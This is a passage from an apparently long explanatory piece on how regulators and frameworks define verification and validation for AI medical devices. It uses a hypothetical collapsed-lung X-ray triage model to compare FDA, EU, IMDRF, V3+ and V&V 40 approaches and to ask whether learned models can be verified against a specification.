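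The Act's vocabulary is less helpful. It uses "validation data" in the machine-learning sense, for data used to evaluate and tune a trained system, while the Medical Device Regulation uses "validation" for fitness for use. A European maker could therefore correctly submit a file in which the "validation data" was not used to show that the device is fit for use. The Act lets makers combine its documentation with what they already prepare for the device rules, so both senses may well appear in the same file.

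As adopted, the EU AI Act gave makers of AI medical devices until 2 August 2027 to meet its requirements for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this deadline to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Many older summaries give only the 2027 date, so the current consolidated text is a safer source for a company planning a launch.

### The FDA's draft for AI devices

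None of these rules gives much detail on what evidence a learned model needs. The FDA gives more in its January 2025 draft guidance, where it also asks applicants not to call tuning "validation". A maker may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

Much of the advice is about keeping the test data separate from development. Makers should describe how they kept the data away from the people developing the model. In general the data should come from sites that supplied nothing for development, and the agency suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. If the maker of the collapsed-lung model took its 400 test X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data, it would probably have to collect more from other hospitals. Suppose the original hospitals use a portable X-ray machine for their sickest patients. The network may learn to recognise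 the machine instead of the collapsed lung, and it would still score well on X-rays from those hospitals. Its score would drop at a hospital that uses its machines differently, so testing there would reveal the problem.

Makers should also fix the study protocol and statistical analysis before they start, and not adjust the model after seeing the results. For the main analysis, the FDA generally expects the maker to compare a confidence limit with a goal set in advance, as the collapsed-lung specification does. An estimate alone, such as a sensitivity of 0.90, is generally not enough.

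One recommendation deals with software that rejects poor images before they reach the model. The rejected images may be the difficult ones, so dropping them can make a model look better than it is. The FDA suggests counting them and assuming, as a worst case, that the model would have got them all wrong. Suppose the collapsed-lung software had rejected 10 more X-rays that did show a collapsed lung. In the worst case it would have found 180 out of 210, a sensitivity of 0.857 with a Wilson lower bound of 0.803, which is below the required 0.85. Even one such rejection would put the bound below 0.85, since 180 out of 201 gives a bound of 0.846.

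The FDA calls the test of the model's accuracy "performance validation". Its purpose is to confirm that "device specifications conform to user needs and intended uses" and that "performance requirements implemented can be consistently fulfilled". The first aim concerns building the right product, and the second concerns building the product right. The FDA groups both under validation, and AI is not the reason, since the wording closely follows its 2002 definition of software validation.

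Combining verification and validation is a problem because evidence that a model meets its requirement doesn't show that the requirement was right. The FDA asks for clinically justified goals, for example from the literature or earlier studies, and a reviewer can reject a weak justification. But a maker could cite credible papers, report the model's sensitivity, and complete a "performance validation" without observing any radiologist using the model's flags.

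Human factors validation covers some of what this leaves out. In these tests, intended users work with the finished device so that the maker can find errors that could seriously harm someone. The FDA requires them for devices with a "critical task", one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. With the collapsed-lung model, the main danger is that a radiologist treats an unflagged X-ray as cleared and leaves it until the end of the shift. Watching a dozen radiologists work through a simulated queue might reveal that mistake, but it wouldn't show whether patients get treated sooner.

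For imaging tools that help a doctor reach a decision, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the tool. The collapsed-lung model only changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so a comparable study would measure how long X-rays with and without a collapsed lung wait to be read when the flags are on and when they are off.

The FDA also wants to know which version the maker tested. If the released version differs, the maker should list the differences and assess their effect on safety and effectiveness. Suppose the developers see that the model missed 20 of the 200 collapsed lungs, lower the threshold to catch a few more, and release that version. The 200 X-rays have now helped to choose the threshold, so they have become tuning data, and nobody has tested the released version. ISO 13485 has an older form of the same rule,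 that makers must validate "representative product" such as initial production units. For software the natural equivalent is the exact build that hospitals will install. (A maker can also get advance permission for specific later changes, through a predetermined change control plan.)

The FDA had not finalized the 2025 draft by early October 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the yearly plan of the FDA's device centre, listed the final version as a second-tier priority. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that it had moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The FDA has promised to update the definitions and section numbers that the draft quotes from the old quality rule.

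### The collapsed-lung model's file

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through the 510(k) route. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. If the collapsed-lung model took this route, a file that followed the draft would look roughly like this.

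| Part of the file | What the maker would put in it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Device description | Adults in emergency departments, radiologists as users, compatible X-ray machines, how a flag moves an X-ray up the queue, who can change the threshold | The intended use, against which everyone judges the rest |
| Software description | The network's design, the training and tuning data, how the developers set the threshold | How the maker built the model |
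| Software testing | Results for rotated images, missing files and flags sent to the wrong patient | Verification |
| Performance testing | Sensitivity and specificity at outside hospitals, with confidence limits and results by age, sex, site and X-ray machine | Mostly verification, under the name of validation |
| Human factors testing | What radiologists did with flagged and unflagged X-rays | Validation, in part |
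| Risk management file | The harm from missed cases and false alarms, and any plan for monitoring the model after release | Whether the maker has controlled the known risks |
| Public summary | The comparison with the predicate, and the main results in plain language | Substantial equivalence |

The draft ends with a fictitious example of a public summary, for a device that looks for "Disease X" in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Its maker trained it on data from 30,000 patients in two hospital networks and tested it on data from 25,000 in five health systems. The goals were lower confidence limits of 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value. The device met both, with estimates of 84% and 55%.

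Yet the table comparing the device with its predicate gives a sensitivity of 87%, the figure from the development data. The predicate's sensitivity is 82%, so the device's advantage on the test data is 2 points, not 5. The summary also labels the training hospitals A and B and the test sites A to E, so it is unclear whether two of the five test sites also supplied training data. The device would still look at least as good as its predicate, but the example shows how easily a development result can be reported in place of a test result, even in a document that warns against it.

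The plain-language part of the summary is more useful. In the FDA's example, 20% of 1,000 patients have the disease, which would lead to 168 correct alarms and 136 false ones, or 0.8 false alarms for each correct one. The same calculation for the collapsed-lung model in an emergency department gives about five false alarms for each correct one. The specification sets no limit on false alarms, so this calculation may be the first place in the file where a reviewer sees how many to expect.

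The reviewer may not be able to do much with the figure. In a 510(k) review, the FDA generally does not assess whether the maker followed the quality rules, including the duty to validate the design. Inspectors can examine the maker's quality records at another time, and Med Device Online's *Navigating The New Era Of Design Controls For SaMDs* notes that since February 2026 they can also routinely read a company's internal audits, which the old rule did not allow. The review depends on how the new device compares with an older one, the predicate. If the predicate sends radiologists five false alarms for every true one and has never shortened anyone's wait for treatment, a new device that only matches it can still reach the market.

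## Evaluation frameworks that add steps between the two

Device rules give makers considerable freedom to decide what counts as validation. Since the 2010s, regulators, engineers and researchers have tried to define it more precisely by splitting it into smaller steps, each with its own evidence. Most of these schemes are voluntary, and several use the same names for different steps.

### What the output means

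The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a scheme for medical software in June 2017 under the code N41. The FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017) adopted it as US guidance that December. N41 asks the maker about three things:

- **Valid clinical association:** whether there is a sound link between the software's output and the condition it targets.
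- **Analytical validation:** whether the software turns its input into accurate, reliable and precise output.
- **Clinical validation:** whether using that output achieves the intended purpose, in the target patients, during actual care.

Boehm's question about the right product covers clinical association in principle, but a team can easily overlook that step. Suppose a program estimates "lung age" from a chest X-ray. Even if it closely matched patients' real ages and gave the same answer every time, doctors wouldn't know whether a lung age of 70 in a 50-year-old means disease. The maker would have to find published research linking lung age to disease, or do the research itself. N41's example of an unproven link is software that combines mood or pollen count with gait and blood pressure to spot a decline in health. The collapsed-lung model doesn't have this problem, because doctors already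 diagnose the condition from X-rays.

N41 separates verification from validation less clearly. Its analytical validation must show that the software meets its specifications, which is verification, and that the specifications conform to user needs, which is part of validation. But the evidence it suggests is ordinary software testing or running the software on past patient data, and neither would show that a sensitivity target of 0.85 suits an emergency department.

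A maker that lacks evidence for any of the three may change the software or narrow the intended use to what the evidence supports. If the developers of the collapsed-lung model have no X-rays of children, they can restrict it to adults. Narrowing the use is honest, but it also gives makers a way to make validation easier.

N41 also recommends independent review for riskier software. It ranks software by how serious the condition is and how directly the output affects care. The model would probably fall in the group where independent review matters more, because a collapsed lung can be critical and the model influences which patients doctors deal with first. The reviewer may be an outside expert or someone inside the company who had no significant part in development and has no conflict of interest.

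The FDA withdrew its version on 7 January 2026, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin reported in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The withdrawal probably changed little for applicants, since the guidance had never altered what they had to submit. IMDRF's page for N41, *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), still lists the document as final.

### A watch that detects an irregular heartbeat

The collapsed-lung model works on images from a hospital's X-ray machines, but a wearable device collects its own data, so errors can enter at the sensor before any algorithm runs. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) proposed the V3 scheme for such devices in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*. They argued that traditional validation confirms only that a product measures what it claims to measure, while a medical measure must also be clinically useful for a defined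 group of patients. They therefore split validation into analytical and clinical validation, as researchers already did for biomarkers in blood and tissue.

One example is a watch that detects atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Its sensor shines light into the skin and records how the reflection changes with each pulse. An algorithm works out the time between beats and looks for an irregular pattern. The evidence under V3, with a usability step that came later, might look like this.

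| Step | Question | Evidence | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the sensor record the signal accurately, and do different watches agree? | Bench tests against known signals, with limits set in advance | The watch's manufacturer |
| Analytical validation | Does the algorithm tell an irregular rhythm from a regular one? | Sensitivity and specificity in volunteers who wear the watch and an electrocardiogram (ECG) recorder together | Whoever developed the algorithm, such as the manufacturer or a drug company running a trial |
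| Clinical validation | Does the watch acceptably detect atrial fibrillation in adults? | A study of people with and without the condition, going about their daily lives | The clinical team that plans to use the watch |
| Usability validation | Can wearers use the watch easily and without harmful mistakes? | Trials of prototypes, then of the finished watch, with typical wearers | The watch's developer |

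Verification is narrower here than in software engineering. It covers the sensor and the first processing of its signal, while analytical validation covers the algorithm's accuracy. Verification still depends on the intended use. Goldsack and colleagues point out that an accurate heart rate is critical for finding atrial fibrillation in high-risk patients but matters less for following the resting heart rate of young athletes. Someone therefore has to decide what error is acceptable before the bench tests begin. In 2020, portable ECG recorders had their own technical standard but optical sensors did not, so manufacturers and regulators had to decide the acceptable error for those sensors.

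Manufacturers may do analytical validation only on a small group of healthy people in a laboratory. For this watch, such a test would provide almost no information about sensitivity, because hardly any of the volunteers would have an irregular heartbeat.

An algorithm can also have good analytical results and still fail clinically. Suppose it checks the rhythm every five minutes and wrongly calls a regular rhythm irregular once in 1,000 checks, a specificity of 99.9%. A healthy person who wears the watch all week has 2,016 checks and gets about two false alarms. If the errors were independent, 87% of healthy wearers would get at least one. Real errors tend to cluster in certain people, so the share would be lower, but the maker would probably still need a rule such as alerting the wearer only after several irregular checks. A study of people wearing the watch for weeks would reveal this problem,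 but comparing individual checks with the ECG would not.

Splitting the steps also saves work when a manufacturer updates a product. If it improves the algorithm without changing the sensor, it has to repeat the analytical validation but can use stored sensor recordings and skip the bench tests.

Researchers have reported these steps unevenly. *Digital Health Technologies for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* sorted published evidence on such devices by V3 step, counting a paper more than once if it covered several steps. Clinical validation appeared in 69% of the evidence and analytical validation in 34%, but only three papers reported verification. Manufacturers may have tested sensors without publishing the results, since often only they have access to the raw signal and they may have no reason to publish bench tests.

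### People who use the device

V3 left usability out, though Goldsack and colleagues acknowledged that a device could do well on all three steps and still be useless if its intended users couldn't operate it. Bakker, Barge and colleagues (2025) added usability as a fourth component in *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability*. They cite a Parkinson's disease study in which tremor data were missing for half the participants because someone had accidentally switched off the permissions that let the smartwatch send its data. They also cite the recall of a glucose meter whose unit of measurement could change when the user replaced the battery. A normal reading of 5.6 in one unit is about 100 in the other, so a user who missed the change could badly misjudge their blood sugar.

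Bench tests of the sensor or a comparison with a laboratory method could easily miss either fault. To find them, the developers write a use specification, which describes who will use the device, where, when and why, and give it the same importance as the technical specification. They then list what users must do, how each task could go wrong and how much harm would follow. Ideally they change the design to make the mistake impossible. If they can't, they add an alarm or an error message, and rely on instructions only as a last resort.

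Usability testing in this sense overlaps with the human factors validation that the FDA requires for some devices. It brings V3+ closer to Boehm's question of whether the right product was built, but the framework still has no step that tests whether patients end up healthier. A watch could pass all four steps by finding brief episodes of atrial fibrillation that doctors would choose not to treat. Bakker and colleagues define clinical utility, the property of making patients healthier, separately from the four steps.

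Clinical validation is easily confused with clinical benefit. *Quality of Evidence in Remote Monitoring of Patients With Liver Cirrhosis*, a review that graded studies by V3+, took clinical validation to mean that using the technology "leads to meaningful clinical benefits". In V3, it means that the device acceptably identifies, measures or predicts a patient's condition. A watch that reliably detects atrial fibrillation but benefits nobody would meet V3's definition but not the review's.

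### How much evidence a model needs

Engineers who simulate medical devices on computers can always run another check on a model, so they need a way to decide when they have done enough. V&V 40, a standard that the American engineering society ASME published in 2018, bases that decision on how people will use the model.

Suppose engineers simulate the stress in an artificial hip. They verify the model by checking that the code is correct and solves the equations accurately, and they validate it by comparing its predictions with measurements on real implants in a test rig. Validation here means agreement with reality, and the user's needs are considered elsewhere. How closely the predictions and measurements have to agree depends on the context of use, which is the role the model plays in answering a specific question. The standard defines model risk as the combination of how much the decision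 rests on the model compared with other evidence and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. If the engineers only use the simulation to choose which hip size to test physically, a rough model may be enough. If the simulation replaces the physical test, they need much stronger evidence.

The FDA took up this approach in January 2025 in draft guidance on AI in applications for drugs and biological products. The draft covers AI whose output supports a decision about a product's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used in drug discovery, according to Mondaq's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its central term is credibility, meaning trust in a model's performance in a particular context of use. A summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, describes a seven-step process. The company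 defines the question, defines the context of use and assesses the model risk. It then plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

In one FDA example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model picks out low-risk patients who can go home after a dose instead of spending a day being monitored in hospital. If the model alone decides, both its influence and the possible harm are high. In another example, a model checks the volume of drug in every vial, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrong volume could still cause serious harm, but the model has less influence, so the risk is lower. A company whose model falls short can add other evidence and rely less on the model, much as a maker can narrow its claim under N41.

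The same reasoning would help with the collapsed-lung model. While it only reorders X-rays that a radiologist will read anyway, a miss delays the diagnosis, which can still be dangerous. If a hospital used the same model to send patients home without a radiologist reading their X-rays, a miss could mean no diagnosis at all, and the same sensitivity of 0.90 would look much worse. V&V 40 gives the maker a reason to set a stricter target for the second use, which a specification alone doesn't. It doesn't specify whether that target should be 0.95 or 0.99, so the maker and its clinical advisers still have to justify a number.

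### Known physics and learned patterns

V&V 40 was written with models built on known science in mind, and a learned model may need a different test. Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors*, argue that it does. Their concern is models that predict a quantity *w* from a set of measurements *X*. For the prediction to be usable, its error must stay below an acceptable limit *ε* in every case the model is meant for:

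$$|f(X)-w|<\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } X \text{ in the region of validity}$$

This is a stricter demand than the collapsed-lung specification makes, since a sensitivity target accepts a certain share of misses.

Nobody can test every case, so engineers have to reason from the cases they tested to the rest. A model built on mechanics might predict the force needed to break a patient's thigh bone from the bone's shape, its density and the direction of the load. If the mechanics is right, these inputs are all that matter, and two bones with the same inputs should break at about the same force in any hospital. A learned model might predict the force just as accurately from age, weight and features of a scan. But if many patients at the next hospital take a drug that weakens bone, and the model has no input for the drug, two patients with identical inputs could have bones that break at very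 different forces.

Viceconti and colleagues conclude that engineers can apply the usual checks to learned models, but that these checks establish credibility only for the cases the test sets cover. They therefore want makers to keep retesting the models after release. Van Calster and colleagues reach a similar view of clinical prediction models, based on how accuracy varies between hospitals.

The contrast is a little overstated, because the physics-based model's wider credibility depends on the assumption that its physics is true and complete, and models of living tissue leave things out too. The paper is also a theoretical argument with no experiments. It covers only continuous quantities, such as a breaking force, so it doesn't strictly apply to a model that sorts X-rays into flagged and unflagged. The concern about missing inputs still applies, though, since the collapsed-lung network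 receives only pixels.

Some models also combine learned patterns with known mechanisms. In one study, researchers trained an algorithm to predict whether emergency patients would over- or underestimate their waiting time, then used its predictions in a simulation of the department to test staffing levels. Ahmadi, Fakhimi and Magnusson (2026) reviewed 90 studies that combine the two approaches in *Hybrid modelling using simulation and machine learning in healthcare*. Of these, 48 (53%) reported validation and 14 (16%) reported verification, including 11 that reported both. The other 39 reported neither.

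Validation mostly meant comparing the model with real data, and many papers mentioned it only briefly. Some teams will have checked their code without writing about it. But an error in how the learned part passes data to the simulation can still produce plausible results. In 37 of the 57 studies that described this exchange, researchers moved the data by hand. Only two studies had reached use or field testing, and both reported verification and validation.

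### From the test set to routine care

A credible prediction can still be of little use to a doctor. Cabitza and Zeitoun (2019), in *The proof of the pudding*, divide validity by what evaluators look at and how widely the result holds. A system has statistical validity if it is accurate on test data, and relational validity if doctors can also make sense of its advice and fit it into their work. A single hospital can establish both. Pragmatic validity requires the system to stay accurate in routine care in several places, and ecological validity requires it to fit people's work in those places, taking into account its effects on their skills and jobs.

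Their example is Pythia, a system that predicts complications after surgery. At a setting that catches 75% of the patients who will have complications, one in three flagged patients has a complication within 30 days. The other two might get extra care they don't need. Measuring statistical validity produces these figures, but it can't settle whether catching those complications justifies the unneeded care. Cabitza and Zeitoun add that a more accurate system might do more harm if doctors trust it so much that they stop looking for other evidence. They accept that relational validity is harder to measure because objective requirements for it are difficult to set. Boehm would have called requirements that aren't objective untestable, which may be one reason researchers so often stop at accuracy.

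Four researchers at IBM and two colleagues there took drug trials as their model instead. In Park, Jackson and colleagues' *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (2020), evaluation runs through five phases. For the collapsed-lung model they might go as follows:

- **Phase 0:** The developers watch how radiologists choose which X-ray to read next, check the data and measure the model's accuracy on stored X-rays.
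- **Phase 1:** They set the threshold, much as a drug company sets a dose, and try the system on radiologists in simulated shifts.
- **Phase 2:** Radiologists use it in a small pilot, and the developers look for unexpected effects.
- **Phase 3:** A randomised trial compares patients' care with and without the flags.
- **Phase 4:** The hospital watches for falling accuracy and other harm.

This order puts users' needs before the first accuracy test, so the developers could learn early that long queues are not why patients wait. It also places accuracy testing in phase 0, the stage where a drug company tests compounds in animals and test tubes, so an accuracy figure settles little.

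The analogy is limited because a drug acts on the body directly, while the flag helps only if a radiologist responds to it. Park and colleagues therefore want the main trial to compare doctors who have the tool with doctors who don't, rather than the tool with doctors. They also admit that a system that keeps learning may have to repeat several phases at once.

### Where each scheme puts an accuracy figure

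*Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), by the FDA statisticians Chen, Lu and Simonetti, uses N41's idea of clinical validation. It treats accuracy in independent patients, ideally from varied hospitals and regions, as the key evidence for clinical validation, and internal validation as only a starting point. *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023), from a group that the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, ran with the World Health Organization, puts technical testing before clinical evaluation and warns that technical criteria may turn out to be clinically irrelevant.

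Take the collapsed-lung model's sensitivity of 0.90 on stored X-rays.

| Scheme | Where the figure belongs |
|---|---|
| N41 | Analytical validation, going by the evidence it suggests, or clinical validation, going by its list of measures |
| V3 and V3+ | Analytical validation |
| V&V 40, as Viceconti and colleagues extend it | Validation, in the sense of agreement with reality |
| FDA draft on drug applications | Evidence of credibility, judged against the context of use and model risk |
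| Cabitza and Zeitoun | Statistical validity |
| Park and colleagues | Phase 0, before the threshold is final |
| Chen and colleagues | Clinical validation, if the patients are independent and represent the intended use |
| ITU | Technical testing, before clinical evaluation |

The figure does not count as verification under any of these schemes, though it would under ISO 9000. Whether it should depends on whether a learned model has a specification in the ordinary sense.

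For a hospital, the larger disagreement is over how much of the maker's clinical validation the figure completes. Chen and colleagues would count a good result in outside patients as most of it, while Park and colleagues would still require four more phases. Some of this difference comes from the devices they have in mind. If a device gives a diagnosis that nobody checks, its accuracy in the right patients is close to a measure of its effect on them. For software that assists a doctor, Chen and colleagues say that evaluators often run a reader study instead. The collapsed-lung model helps a patient only if a radiologist opens the X-ray sooner, so a sensitivity of 0.90 on stored images leaves most of its clinical validation undone, even if every image came from another hospital.

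## Whether a learned model has a specification to be verified against

Under ISO 9000, the maker of the collapsed-lung model is doing verification when it compares the model's sensitivity with the target of 0.85. Some software engineers object that a learned model can't be verified because it has no specification. If they are right, Boehm's verification question doesn't apply to the central part of a medical AI system, and every accuracy figure in the maker's file belongs under validation.

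The objection runs as follows:

1. To verify a product is to compare what it does with a specification, which settles whether any given output is correct.
2. Developers use machine learning for tasks where nobody can write such a specification.
3. A learned model therefore has no specification, and nobody can verify it.
4. An accuracy test shows how often the model agrees with labelled examples, and people then judge whether that is good enough for the use they have in mind. A judgement about users' needs is validation.

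Kästner's Carnegie Mellon University textbook, *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), contrasts two small programs. One returns the date after a given date. Its specification names the Gregorian calendar and the allowed inputs, so a version that got 99% of dates right would have a bug. The other decides whether a radiology image shows signs of cancer. Developers can describe that task in a sentence, but they can't write down which patterns of pixels make the answer yes. They also accept some wrong answers, and Kästner writes that "a single wrong prediction is not a reason to reject a model."

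One wrong dose for a 12-year-old proved that the ward's dose calculator had an error in its code. But the collapsed-lung model met its specification despite missing 20 of 200 collapsed lungs, so none of those misses counts as a defect.

Kästner traces the difference to two kinds of reasoning. A programmer reasons deductively from a rule to particular cases, and can say for certain when a case breaks the rule. Training is inductive: the algorithm infers a rule from cases, and more data can support that rule but never guarantee it. He compares learned models with Newton's laws, which give wrong answers at very high speeds but excellent ones for everyday purposes. He judges both by whether they are good enough for the job, so he advises developers not to call a model "correct" or talk about "model bugs".

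### Training as a search for requirements

If accuracy testing is validation, training can't be the equivalent of writing code to a specification. Kästner compares training with requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a system should do. An analyst infers what a ward needs by interviewing nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and a training algorithm similarly infers a rule that fits thousands of labelled X-rays. On this view the trained network is itself the specification, and the only coding left is to turn it into software that hospitals can run, which is largely automatic.

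The comparison explains why developers who want a better model usually look to the data first. A developer should worry about leaving out some of the patients, just as an analyst worries about leaving out some of a system's users. A maker that trained the collapsed-lung model only on adults has in effect never asked about children. Kästner points out that validation is harder for the developer. A pharmacist can read a dosing rule and object to it, but nobody can read a model's millions of numbers and see that they are wrong for some patients.

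Treating the network as its own specification has a weakness as an argument against verification, because the network then meets its specification whatever it does, even when it misses a collapsed lung. Such a specification can't be used to judge the network. The hospital also wants a model that finds collapsed lungs, which is a standard outside the network. The idea does allow one exact and useful check, which is whether the software installed at the hospital gives the same score as the developers' copy for the same X-ray, apart from rounding. This would catch a mistake in how the hospital's version scales image brightness.

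Kästner concedes in his lecture slides, *Model Quality 1*, that software engineers rarely establish correctness either, since testing can find bugs but can't show that none remain, and that "good enough" is a common standard for ordinary software. He adds that the comparison with verification and validation will probably confuse most people without a long explanation. In the book he accepts that complete specifications are rare and that engineers routinely work with vague ones.

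Conventional and learned software therefore differ less than the numbered argument implies, but they still differ. One of his examples is a function that computes tax deductions, and its one-paragraph description refers to part of the US tax code. Two engineers who disagree about a result can consult the tax code, but two radiologists who disagree about an X-ray have no such text.

### Programs that nobody can check

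To test a program, a tester needs a test oracle, a means of knowing the correct output for a given input. The dose calculator's output can be checked by hand. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Weyuker (1982) called a program non-testable if no oracle exists or if finding the correct output is too difficult in practice. An obvious case is a program that people write to find an answer they don't already have. Conventional software had this problem long before hospitals adopted neural networks.

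Lacking an oracle and lacking a specification are different problems, though people who raise the objection tend to confuse them. "Flag the X-ray if the patient has a collapsed lung" clearly states what the model must do, because the patient either has air between the lung and the chest wall or doesn't. Developers can't write the steps that lead from pixels to the answer, but a specification doesn't normally need them. A route planner's specification can require the shortest route without explaining how to find it.

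The lack of an oracle is the more practical obstacle. A panel of three radiologists can decide the correct reading of 400 test X-rays, but not of every X-ray the emergency department takes. The maker therefore knows the right answer only for a sample, and it paid for each of those answers.

Another reason not to require a model to be right every time is that no model could meet that requirement. A small lung collapse may leave no visible trace on an X-ray and still appear on a CT scan. If two X-rays look the same and only one of the patients has a collapsed lung, no program that sees only the X-rays can be right about both. Radiologists would fail the requirement too. The maker therefore specifies how often the model must be right.

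### What a target of 0.85 verifies

Many engineers would answer the objection by pointing to that rate. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a review of 163 papers, describes measures such as precision and recall (the machine-learning names for positive predictive value and sensitivity) as critical acceptance criteria. It also cites Berry, who defines an AI application's specification by the performance values acceptable in a given context.

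A sensitivity target fits the ordinary definition of a specification, although testers check it against a rate measured over many patients instead of a single output. Engineers have long verified requirements of this kind, such as a limit on how often a component may fail. Kästner argues that models are different because rerunning one on the same X-ray doesn't bring anyone closer to the right answer, whereas timing a program again improves the estimate of its speed. That is true of a single X-ray, but testing more patients does improve the estimate of the model's sensitivity, which is what the specification covers.

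The collapsed-lung model passes because its score of 180 out of 200 has a Wilson 95% interval of 0.851 to 0.934. It is less clear what the maker can conclude from this about the next patient who arrives with a collapsed lung.

The maker knows for certain only how the model performed on those 200 X-rays. If the 200 patients are like a random sample of future patients, the model will probably miss between 7 and 15 of every 100 collapsed lungs. The calculation can't show whether they are, because it would give the same interval for 200 patients from one hospital as for 200 from twenty.

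Even in the right population, a model's average sensitivity may not match its sensitivity for most groups of patients. Suppose 160 of the 200 patients had a large collapse and 40 a small one, and the model found 156 of the large ones and 24 of the small ones. The total is still 180, but the model misses 2.5% of large collapses and 40% of small ones. At a hospital where half the collapses are small, its overall sensitivity would be about 0.79. Its sensitivity for small collapses is also uncertain, because the interval for 24 out of 40 runs from 0.45 to 0.74.

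The doctor doesn't know in advance which patients have a collapsed lung, but does know whether the model flagged their X-rays. The specification doesn't cover how likely a flagged or unflagged patient is to have one. In the emergency department, where 2 in every 100 X-rays show a collapse, about 16% of flagged patients have one, compared with about 1 in 440 unflagged patients.

Luck also affects the verdict. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 0.90 would find 180 or more of 200 in only about 56% of such tests, so an adequate model could easily fail. A model whose true sensitivity is 0.85 would pass about 1 time in 40. With the dose calculator, every competent tester who tries the same ages reaches the same verdict. If the calculator gives the right dose at 12, 13 and 60, the tester can also be fairly confident about an untested age such as 35, because the specification treats everyone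 aged 12 or over alike and the code is short enough to read.

Software testers often divide inputs into groups that the specification treats alike and try one or two from each. Developers can similarly group test X-rays by the size of the collapse or the type of machine and measure the model's accuracy in each group. But they need many X-rays in every group, because finding one small collapse doesn't show that the model will find the next one.

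Comparing the model with 0.85 is verification of a claim about a rate in patients like those tested. Choosing 0.85 is validation, and Kästner is right that much of the difficulty lies there. He notes that 99% accuracy could be excellent for predicting cancer and terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions, while 10% might be useful in drug discovery, where researchers will look through many false leads. But where 1 person in 2,000 has cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time.

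Testing a model's accuracy verifies it only if the developers set a target beforehand. Kästner's description of accuracy testing as validation fits the practice, common in research, of measuring accuracy first and then deciding that it is good enough. It fits less well when a maker fixes the target, the patients and the statistical method before the test, as the FDA's draft guidance recommends.

### Writing a specification for the data

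A single target leaves out which patients it applies to. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes a way to specify this. The authors work on automated driving at the car-parts maker DENSO, and they wanted to fit machine learning into the conventional sequence of requirements, design and verification. In their scheme, the requirement is a description of the test data, and the training data are an indirect part of the design.

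| Stage | Conventional software | Kuwajima and colleagues' scheme | The collapsed-lung model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A document that defines correct outputs | A description of the test data, with a performance target for each condition | The mix of patients, machines and sizes of collapse, with a sensitivity target for each |
| Design | Drawings and detailed component designs | The training data, the structure of the network and the training settings | The labelled X-rays and how the developers trained on them |
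| Verification | Tests against the document | Performance on the test data, plus checks of robustness and interpretability | Sensitivity in each group, plus checks that small changes to an image don't change the flag |

One example is the specification for a camera system that tells pedestrians from vehicles. It assumes that 40% of driving happens on fine days, 30% on fine nights, 20% on rainy days and 10% on rainy nights, and sets separate targets for each condition. On fine days the system must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, because there are many pedestrians and they take priority. On rainy nights both targets are 85%.

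Makers usually collect one set of data and split it into training and test parts. Kuwajima and colleagues object that the two parts then resemble each other, while nobody knows how either relates to the conditions in which people will use the product. With a written description of the intended conditions, the maker can collect test data that fits them and later compare real patients against them. For the collapsed-lung model, a separate target for small collapses would have exposed the 40% miss rate at once.

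This requires more data. If the observed sensitivity is 0.90, the maker needs about 200 X-rays showing a collapsed lung to put the lower bound above 0.85. Meeting that target in each of four conditions would take about 800 such X-rays. If 2 in every 100 emergency X-rays show a collapse, the maker would have to look through about 40,000 to find them.

The 400 labelled X-rays are only examples, and a program that merely stored them with their answers would score perfectly. The description of the data is closer to a specification because it also covers X-rays that nobody has collected yet. But it specifies only how often the model must be right under each condition, not which X-rays it must get right.

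The list of conditions is also never complete. Kuwajima and colleagues mention that pedestrians may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas, and that one catalogue of hazards for computer vision had 1,469 entries. Ten yes-or-no characteristics of a patient and an X-ray produce 1,024 combinations, most of which would have no cases in any test set of realistic size. Kuwajima and colleagues found no organised method for describing the assumed conditions or judging whether test data were complete. Heyn, Mao and colleagues, in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, still call specifying data requirements a challenge, and suggest deriving them from cause-and-effect diagrams drawn by experts in the field. *From Failure to Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that engineers still need a systematic process for working out the requirements of learned systems.

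Calling the training data a design is less convincing. An engineer can check a component against its detailed design, but training data don't determine what the network will do with a particular X-ray, and the same data can produce a somewhat different network if the random starting numbers change. Kuwajima and colleagues themselves regard the lack of a design specification as unavoidable, and ask developers to record the data, settings and random starting numbers so that others can repeat the training. This is closer to how device makers validate a process such as sterile packing than to checking a component against its design.

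In the same paper, Kuwajima and colleagues asked whether 366 measures from an established family of software quality standards still made sense for a learned model, given four weaknesses of such models. They judged that 20 of the 1,464 combinations of measure and weakness caused a problem, eight of them because of missing requirements. These judgements are the researchers' own, but they suggest that most of the usual measures of software quality still apply to learned models. However, one of the eight problems affects the number of incorrect functions, a measure central to verification.

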